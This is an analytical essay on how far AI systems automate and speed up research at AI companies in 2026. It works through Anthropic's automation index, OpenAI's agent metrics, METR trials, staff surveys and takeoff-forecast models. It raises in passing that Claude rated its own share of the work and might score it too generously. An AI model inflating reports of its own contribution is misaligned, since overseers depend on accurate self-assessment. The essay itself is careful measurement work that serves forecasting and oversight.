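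As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The figure is a share of lines of production code, and it probably understates Claude's contribution to that code. Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include automatically generated code that no person typed. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code. This wider definition suits a model of AI research better because researchers write a lot of experimental code, but the 90 percent is only an estimate.

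Coding is only part of research, so neither percentage is f. If coding took half of researchers' hours before AI, AI doing 80 percent of the coding would make f at most 40 percent.

Much of Claude's code also adds to what people write rather than replacing it. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so if Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent would be 1.6 times an engineer's 2024 output. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5 percent for the rest to fall below the 2024 level. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Such work raises Claude's share of the code without replacing anything people did before, and it can add to their work because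 human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

### Anthropic's automation index

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies and rates how far AI automates each. O\*NET is a database that divides about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research.

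| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large pieces of the task | Direct AI closely, make decisions and combine the pieces |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
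| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright introduced the index in an Anthropic post in September 2026. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's share of each one every month. Claude made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the evidence came from internal work records, including Slack messages. Decisions that people make in conversation may leave little trace in such records.

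Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. That share was 1 percent in March, 3 percent in April, 12 percent in May, 14 percent in June, 22 percent in July and 26 percent in August. Globaia's November edition gives no later figures. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

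In Anthropic's comparison, Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time, whereas two staff members rating the same task matched exactly 35 percent of the time. Claude therefore seems no less consistent than a person. But these percentages don't show whether it tends to rate its own work too generously, and a small bias would matter. At least 64 percent of the work was at level 3 in August. If Claude wrongly rated a tenth of that work as level 4, the index would rise by about six points.

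A modeler estimating f also has to choose which level counts as automated. Depending on that choice, the same August ratings give three values of f, which imply very different labor multipliers under Amdahl's law.

| What counts as automated | f | Labor multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 and above | More than 90% | More than 10 |
| Level 4 and above | 26% | 1.35 |
| Level 5 | 0% | 1 |

None of these is right, because people save some time at level 3 and still spend some at level 4. A modeler would also have to weight the tasks by the hours each took before AI.

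The index's growth is an even poorer guide than its level. In Kwa's timelines model, a share that starts at 1 percent reaches only about 2 percent after five months, even if automation responds to capability as strongly as his range allows. The index rose from 1 to 26 percent over the same length of time. Research may be automating faster than Kwa assumed, but a cutoff between two levels can also cause such a jump. If many tasks are just below level 4, a modest improvement in AI moves them all past the cutoff, although each may take people only slightly less time than it did a month earlier. A modeler who fitted f's S-shaped curve to the index could therefore predict a takeoff that is far too fast.

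Epoch AI's own ratings show where human work remains. They put writing code, generating training data, launching training runs and reviewing code at level 4, and choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release at level 1. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and warns that AI might not need some of the listed tasks, such as writing memos to share results.

An outside investigation of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and found that AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence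 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use the assessment to check the index task by task.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Because the claim is about the kind of task AI can do, it doesn't show what share of the company's research such tasks make up.

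OpenAI does publish some measures of quantity. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, or about 76 percent of all working time. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The agents' share of working time would equal f only if an hour of agent time replaced an hour of a researcher's time and the agents did nothing that people wouldn't have done anyway. An agent that monitors a training run all day, for example, may save a researcher only a few minutes.

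OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of tasks. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. This breakdown shows how agents' effort is divided among tasks, but not what share of research they perform, because it includes no human work.

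Success rates are closer to what a modeler needs. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests and estimate how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

An intervention might take a minute or an hour, so the amount of human work left is unknown. If agents do tasks that used to take half of all research time, but an average six-hour task still needs an hour of human help, research labor rises 1.7-fold instead of twofold. The success rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents and whose outcomes the classifier could determine. The tasks researchers kept are probably harder for AI.

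A small piece of evidence from OpenAI comes closer to measuring work that people no longer do. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they ask those questions instead. Attendance also fell in 2026 at sessions that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them to focus on other improvements. The evidence covers a narrow kind of work, but it reflects hours that people used to spend on research and now spend on something else.

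### Finished tasks and useful research

AI can complete a task without producing anything a research team would use. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction, so an agent could pass by carefully running an experiment that wasn't worth running.

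Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress in closing the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97 percent of the gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

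The AI agents completed this project almost alone and scored much higher than the two researchers, but they had about ten times as many working hours, assuming the researchers worked ordinary weeks. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. According to Anthropic, the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, where a company would want to use it. Counting the whole project as automated would therefore overstate how much useful research AI had done.

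Tests of research judgment have a related weakness, because their results depend on which decisions they include. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A judge that knew how each session ended preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But in another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were good choices, the judge would prefer the AI's suggestion about a quarter of the time overall. AI could still help by suggesting alternatives, but these results don't justify treating the choice of next steps as automated.

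### Turning time horizons into a share

METR's time horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest was about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current test tasks. Kwa suggests combining time horizons with a guess at how long research tasks are to estimate how quickly automation rises as AI improves. The same method can produce f itself. For each task length, the modeler multiplies the share of researchers' hours spent on tasks of that length by AI's success rate on them, then adds up the results.

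Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and AI's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. AI then completes 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of 4-hour tasks, 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, 20 percent of 64-hour tasks and 6 percent of 256-hour tasks. The next table gives f for three invented ways of dividing researchers' hours among these five lengths, from shortest to longest. The last column assumes the horizon in real research is a quarter as long as on METR's tests.

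| Division of researchers' hours | f, 16-hour horizon | f, 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly short tasks (40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%) | 71% | 51% |
| Equal (20% each) | 50% | 31% |
| Mostly long tasks (5, 10, 15, 30 and 40%) | 29% | 14% |

A single measured horizon is therefore compatible with an f of 14 percent or 71 percent. Better data on researchers' time would narrow the range, but the length of a task is partly a matter of definition. A three-month project can be counted as one task of about 500 hours or as hundreds of tasks of an hour or two. Splitting it up raises f even though AI has not improved. Epoch AI split tasks in its own list when AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires a prior judgment about what AI will find difficult.

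METR's test tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no category of task neatly. The essay rejects extending time horizons to AI research and, for now, expects more from people and AI working together. If the omitted work took 30 percent of researchers' hours and AI did none of it, the middle estimate would fall from 50 percent to 35 percent.

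The method is just as sensitive when used to estimate how fast f rises. If hours are divided equally, doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours raises f from 50 to 59 percent, so AI takes over about a fifth of the remaining human work. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks and estimates that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining work with each doubling. Time horizons are good evidence that f is rising, but weak evidence of its level or speed without data on how researchers spend their time.

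### Choosing a value for f

Kwa's guess for January 2026 is 25 to 50 percent, but Anthropic's index was still below 1 percent in February. The index's later figure of 26 percent falls within Kwa's range only by coincidence. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code but led only 12 percent of the work. These numbers don't contradict one another because they measure different things.

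An invented company shows how they can all be true. Its researchers used to spend 100 hours on their work, and the last column gives the hours they now spend on the same work, including checking. Both kinds of coding produce the same number of lines per hour.

| Work | Hours before AI | Level | Lines written by AI | Human hours now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 26 | 4 | 94% | 6 |
| Difficult coding | 24 | 3 | 65% | 14 |
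| Designing and analyzing experiments | 40 | 3 | – | 30 |
| Setting priorities and allocating compute | 10 | 1 | – | 10 |

AI writes 80 percent of this company's code, leads 26 percent of its work, and leads or collaborates on 90 percent. The same work now takes 60 human hours instead of 100, so the share to use in a takeoff model, f, is 40 percent, and research labor rises 1.67-fold.

The index doesn't determine f. If AI saved no time on the level 3 work, f would be 20 percent, and if it halved the time for that work, f would be 52 percent. Kwa's guess could likewise have been right in January, when AI led almost nothing, if the time savings came from work where AI only assisted or collaborated.

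Using the code share as f would cause a large error. With the exponent of 0.275 used earlier, an f of 80 percent gives a progress multiplier of 1.56, compared with 1.15 for 40 percent. The effect on the forecast is even larger, because f also sets the starting point on the automation curve. With Kwa's growth rate and range of slopes, starting at 80 percent instead of 40 puts the model one to three years ahead.

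The right value also depends on whether a model uses the share of research tasks that AI performs or the share it could perform. Davidson counts tasks that AI could readily perform, while Anthropic's index measures the work AI does at the company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption may lead companies to keep employing people for research that AI could do. Kwa calls f the fraction of "automatable" tasks in one place and "automated" tasks in another, so his model has no delay between the two. The delay is probably short in AI companies, but it could make the index too low for a model like Davidson's.

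Better measurements are feasible. Kwa proposes judging whether agents succeed in realistic use and estimating how long each task would take a person. OpenAI already has both kinds of data, but it would also need to count the research hours that people never hand to an agent and the time they spend intervening. Anthropic could record how many hours people spent on each of its 378 kinds of task before and after AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. That would avoid giving AI credit for useless output, but somebody would have to decide who produced an advance when a person had the idea and an agent did the rest.

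Until such data exist, Kwa's guess of 25 to 50 percent remains a reasonable range for f. The upper half of that range is more plausible for the second half of 2026, since AI now does at least large pieces of a task in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's work.

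## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

A forecast based on the progress multiplier needs a present-day value for M. Nobody can observe M directly, since that would take a second copy of the same company working without AI. Researchers have instead run randomized trials of AI coding tools, asked employees how much AI helps them, measured how much code people produce, and tracked how fast one company's models improve. The trials are best at isolating the effect of AI, but they cover only coding. The pace of model improvement is much closer to what a takeoff model needs, but it also depends on things other than AI help.

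### Randomized trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. It then randomly allowed or disallowed AI use on each of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

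The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

Because the developers listed their tasks before the draw, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or more numerous, smaller changes. Some earlier field studies, which found gains of 14 to 51 percent, had this problem because they counted lines of code or code submissions. But the trial covered developers who knew their code extremely well and worked on projects with strict standards, and the AI they used is now long out of date. The gap between what they believed and what the trial measured is still useful. They believed AI saved 20 percent of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19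 percent longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits needed 4 percent less. These are speedup factors of 1.22 and 1.04, though both confidence intervals include 1, which means no effect.

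METR calls this result unreliable and thinks it is probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

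A trial can miss much of the benefit if developers leave out the tasks AI speeds up most. Suppose AI makes a developer 10 times as fast on a fifth of their work, measured in hours without AI, and 1.04 times as fast on the rest. The overall speedup is 1.27, but the trial will show only 1.04 if the developer never submits that fifth.

Better AI makes this problem worse, because more people refuse to work without it. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules.

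### Asking employees

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much more they get done with AI.

| Date | AI | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 1.25x (median) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 people, all heavy users | 2x (median), over 3x (mean) |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 employees from research teams | 4x (median) |
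| Autumn 2026 | Most capable internal model | Staff who used it, in informal polls and interviews | About 12x (average) |

The September figure comes from the AI Futures Project. The November figure comes from a post by the forum user wunan, who quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk. Wijk suspected the answers were inflated. The Indian Express reports the latest figure, from METR's investigation of the company, and says it is double what employees had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

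The first two surveys covered heavy users, while the March poll covered research staff more broadly. Heavy users usually report larger gains, so the increase from 1.25x to 4x would probably have been larger if the same group had been surveyed each time. Respondents in every row could also be overestimating their gains, and the change in who was surveyed doesn't correct for that.

Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below 4x. The poll asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still counted such work. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive. They said they would not otherwise have done 27 percent of the Claude-assisted work, or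 about 16 percent of all their work. If that part were worth nothing, the gain would shrink from 50 percent to about 26 percent.

To separate the two effects, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. If Anthropic's employees were reporting speed when they answered 4x, and the same ratio applied to them, their work would be 1.9 to 2.7 times as valuable. Dividing 4 by the overstatement in the 2025 trial also gives 2.7. Both corrections assume that people at an AI company misjudge AI's effect about as much as people elsewhere.

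METR's sample also has problems. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and academics and students made up more than a third of the sample. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

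Greenblatt's estimate falls within METR's range. According to the AI Futures Project, he privately put the speedup in all AI research labor at 1.7x. Kokotajlo used this figure, along with the trials and Anthropic's surveys, to estimate a 2x speedup for coding alone. Greenblatt's figure is useful as an informed outsider's judgment, but the AI Futures Project gives no method for it, so nobody else can check how he reached it.

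### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa avoids asking people how productive they feel. He starts from the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026. (Anthropic describes the baseline period inconsistently, but code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so this matters little.) If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas function he uses, introduced earlier, becomes

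research output = (code)^0.5 · (other work)^0.5

The amounts of code and other work both equal 1 before AI. With this function, researchers get the most done if they keep spending half their time on coding, however fast it becomes. They therefore do as much other work as before, while the amount of code rises to 8. Research output becomes 8^0.5 · 1^0.5, or about 2.83 times what it was.

Kwa then varies how easily code and other work substitute for each other. For each elasticity of substitution, he calculates how much faster coding must have become for researchers to choose to write eight times as much code.

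| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Time spent coding with AI | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When coding and other research work are poor substitutes, extra code adds little without more of the other work. Researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. When the two are good substitutes, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the eightfold increase. The extra code is worth more to them, but they do less of the other work, and these effects almost cancel, so research output stays near 2.8x.

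This is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the actual 8-fold rise. If it had risen 50-fold, the same equations would give 3.7x for an elasticity of 0.5 and 13.5x for an elasticity of 2. The method will become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The result is also much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Research output only doubled with a share of one third, but rose 4.3-fold with a share of 70 percent. Anthropic could determine the share from records of how its staff spent their time before AI.

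### What could bring the figure below 2

In a second version of the calculation, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code. If researchers write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast, for example, they write high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Research output then rises 2.3- to 2.7-fold, depending on how much of each kind they wrote before. Kwa thinks three further problems are serious enough to push the gain below 2x.

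AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. The resulting 4.4-fold rise in code gives a research gain of 1.84x to 2.08x in the version with two kinds of code.

The timing of the increase is some evidence against a larger correction. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of the later growth should be real. Many Anthropic employees also think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but is now about as good. But researchers won't notice bloat if there is so much code that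 they stop reading it.

Another problem is code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. He argues that such code can't be worthless. If people produce it up to 25 times as fast as they could by hand, and choose to spend an hour on it rather than on writing important code by hand, each line must be worth at least 1/25 as much as a line of the important code. This minimum is very low, and it holds only if people spend their time sensibly.

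Kwa's third concern is that researchers may spend more time coding with AI because it can be more fun than planning experiments. Suppose they raise their coding time from 50 to 70 percent for that reason alone. Their other work falls to 60 percent of its earlier level, and research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8 × 0.6, or 2.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold. If coding takes up 75 percent of their time, research output only doubles.

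Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, suggests that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Together, these corrections leave around 2.5 times as much useful code and lower the estimated gain in research output from 2.83x to 1.6x. Rush agrees that a twofold gain is plausible, but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, partly because AI also helps with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected figure would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x.

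Rush's objection is persuasive, because Kwa's equations don't measure whether the additional code was useful. Some evidence from outside AI companies suggests that problems can grow faster than output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 their individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code submission had all grown several times faster than those gains. Code review is part of the "other work" in Kwa's function. If code review took up an extra fifth of the time left for that work, the 2.83x would fall to about 2.5x.

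Estimating how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand runs into the same difficulty. METR (2026) did this using records of seven technical employees' Claude Code sessions and found that AI made the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Epoch AI used language models to make similar estimates for software engineers. It also treats its estimates as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

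### How fast Anthropic's models improve

In July 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", the doubling of overall progress discussed earlier. By September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger Zvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which takes the figure from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

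None of this contradicts Kwa, because his 2.83x is a gain in researchers' output. With the exponents used earlier, that gain makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. If software accounts for two-thirds of overall progress, overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up research. In its public August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section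 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in July.

METR then published its own estimate in November, after the 11-week investigation mentioned in the previous section. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and it attributes most of the speedup to AI.

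"Most" covers a wide range. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19. If AI accounts for just over half of the additional 9 points, the company would still gain about 14.5 points a year without it, so AI makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. If AI accounts for all 9 points, it makes progress 1.9 times as fast. Only the upper end of this range is close to a doubling.

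Today's speedup could be higher than this figure. AI already helped a little before October 2025, so the speedup relative to no AI at all is somewhat larger. METR also found that AI's contribution grew during the year, so the average understates the latest value.

The measurement relies on benchmarks, which mostly consist of well-specified tasks, and AI companies may be improving faster on those than on the rest of what AI needs to do. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress has otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump, which Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts, would not justify a lasting multiplier.

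Outsiders cannot resolve this because Anthropic redacted evidence, and METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defends the redactions by saying that describing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster.

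On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The announcement is therefore not a measurement of 2x today.

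METR's result can also be used to check the surveys. Even if AI caused the entire 1.9-fold acceleration, the exponents used earlier imply a speedup equivalent to researchers working 5 to 6.5 times as fast, about half the 12x they reported. The newest model was available for only part of the year, which explains some of the difference. If the survey answers were closer to parallel gains, 12x would be equivalent to a serial speedup of only 3.5x, and the surveys would no longer conflict with METR's result.

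### Choosing a value for M

METR's estimate is the best starting point because it is the only one that begins with actual progress in AI. If AI makes overall progress 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast, and software accounts for between half and two-thirds of that progress, M is between 1.5 and 2.8. A value of about 2 is reasonable for Anthropic in autumn 2026. No comparable outside assessment exists for other companies, so using this value for them is a guess.

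An M of 2 is hard to reconcile with the task share suggested in the previous section. With the exponent of 0.275 for parallel labor, an f of 50 percent gives an M of only 1.2, and an M of 2 would require an f of about 92 percent. Treating the time saved as a serial gain raises the M for an f of 50 percent to 1.5, which is at the bottom of the range. AI may be helping in ways that f leaves out, such as improving the choice of experiments. Otherwise, either the exponents are too low or METR overestimates how much AI helps.

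The table converts each estimate into M. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that gains in their output are serial, and that, in the rows that measure coding, AI helps only with coding.

| Level | Estimate | Period | Figure | Implied M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | First trial, Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | 0.84x | 0.95 |
| Coding | Second trial, METR | From August 2025 | 1.04x to 1.22x | 1.01 to 1.06 |
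| Coding | Code merged per person, Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 1.8 |
| Researcher output | Value of work, survey by METR | Early 2026 | 1.4x to 2x | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Researcher output | Greenblatt's private estimate, from the AI Futures Project | 2026 | 1.7x | 1.3 |
| Researcher output | Central estimate, Kwa | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5x | 1.7 |
| Researcher output | Staff poll, Anthropic | March 2026 | 4x | 2.1 |
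| Researcher output | Staff polls and interviews, The Indian Express | Autumn 2026 | 12x | 3.9 |
| Overall R&D pace | Anthropic's estimate, from Zvi | September 2026 | At least 1.5x | At least 1.75 to 2 |
| Overall R&D pace | METR's assessment, from The Indian Express | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9x, mostly due to AI | 1.5 to 2.8 |

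## Running the same forecast with each input

A leading AI company in 2026 has a task share of 25 to 50 percent and a progress multiplier of about 2. To get a takeoff date from either number, the modeler also has to decide how it will rise as AI improves. Forecasting the same stretch of progress with each input shows how much the choice between them matters.

### One gap, four answers

Suppose effective compute has to grow by four factors of ten before AI can do all research tasks, and that without AI help it would grow by one factor of ten a year. People alone would take four years. If x is the fraction of the gap already crossed and m(x) is the speedup from AI at that point, then

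years = 4 · ∫ dx / m(x), from x = 0 to x = 1

In the task-share version, f rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent, so 1−f equals 0.8·(1−x). If tasks cannot substitute for one another, m is 1/(1−f), and

4 · ∫ 0.8·(1−x) dx = 4 · 0.8 / 2 = 1.6 years

With ρ at −2, m is (1−f)^(−1.5), and

4 · ∫ [0.8·(1−x)]^1.5 dx = 4 · 0.8^1.5 / 2.5 = 1.1 years

In the multiplier version, the modeler chooses where m starts and ends. Starting at 1.25 matches a 20 percent share under Amdahl's law. If m then grows by the same percentage over each equal step until it reaches b,

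4 · ∫ dx / [1.25 · (b/1.25)^x] = (4/1.25) · (1 − 1.25/b) / ln(b/1.25)

This gives 1.7 years if b is 5 and 1.0 if b is 25.

| Input | Speedup at start | Halfway | At end | Years | Years with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task share, no substitution | 1.25 | 2.5 | Unlimited | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Task share, ρ = −2 | 1.4 | 4.0 | Unlimited | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Multiplier rising to 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
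| Multiplier rising to 25 | 1.25 | 5.6 | 25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The first and third rows differ by only about seven weeks, although one ends with an unlimited speedup and the other with a speedup of 5. Their speedups are the same at the start and halfway, and little work remains by the time they diverge widely. Changing ρ or the final multiplier has a much larger effect because it changes the speedup in the middle of the gap.

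The path between the two ends matters just as much. Under Amdahl's law, if f rises at a constant rate, 1/m falls at a constant rate, so m rises slowly at first and very quickly at the end. A modeler could use that path for a multiplier too, or let m rise by equal amounts instead of equal percentages.

| How the speedup rises from 1.25 | Years if it ends at 5 | Years if it ends at 25 |
|---|---|---|
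| 1/m falls evenly, as under Amdahl's law | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Equal percentages | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Equal amounts | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Two modelers could therefore agree that AI speeds up research 1.25-fold now and 25-fold later, but their estimates of the time between those two points could still differ by more than a factor of three.

The basic calculation leaves out compute limits and diminishing returns. It also assumes that AI speeds up all growth in effective compute, including growth from buying chips. Compute limits affect the task-share rows because f gives a gain in research labor. Applying the earlier exponent of 0.275 raises the forecasts in those rows from 1.6 and 1.1 years to 3.0 and 2.6 years. The multiplier rows stay the same because a progress multiplier should already account for limited compute.

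Diminishing returns affect all four rows if the four human-only years depend on a growing staff and more chips. A company that crosses the gap in 1.6 years has had much less time to hire people and buy hardware. The last column of the first table allows for this with β at 0.5, on the assumptions that all growth comes from software and that research input grows just fast enough to keep progress steady without AI. The crossing time T then solves

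∫ 10^(u/2) / m(u) du, from 0 to 4 = ∫ 10^(t/2) dt, from 0 to T

where u is the number of factors of ten crossed. No such correction applies when the human-only time already assumes constant staff and compute, as it does in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast.

### A task share inside, a speedup outside

The AI Futures Model uses a measured speedup to estimate a task share, then uses the task share to forecast later speedups. The forecast starts with effective compute, which determines the share of coding tasks AI can do, and outputs the progress multiplier. The model divides human coders and the compute for AI coders among those tasks in the most productive way, adds up the results with a ρ of −2, and takes the square root of the total to get serial coding labor. It then combines that labor with experiment compute, multiplies by research taste, and puts the result into the growth equation.

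Nobody has measured this model's task-share curve, so the model's developers fit it to an estimate of how much AI helps coders today. In early 2026, they estimated that having AI was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers. With ρ at −2 and plenty of AI labor, that implies AI was doing about 32 percent of coding tasks. With no substitution, the same estimate would imply 44 percent. An error in the estimated uplift therefore affects the task share and every later date in the forecast.

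Fitting the curve also requires knowing how the difficulty of coding tasks varies and how capable AI must be to do all the coding. According to the AI Futures Project, the first determines whether automation comes gradually or almost all at once. Since August 2026, the model has been able to calculate the second from how fast uplift is growing.

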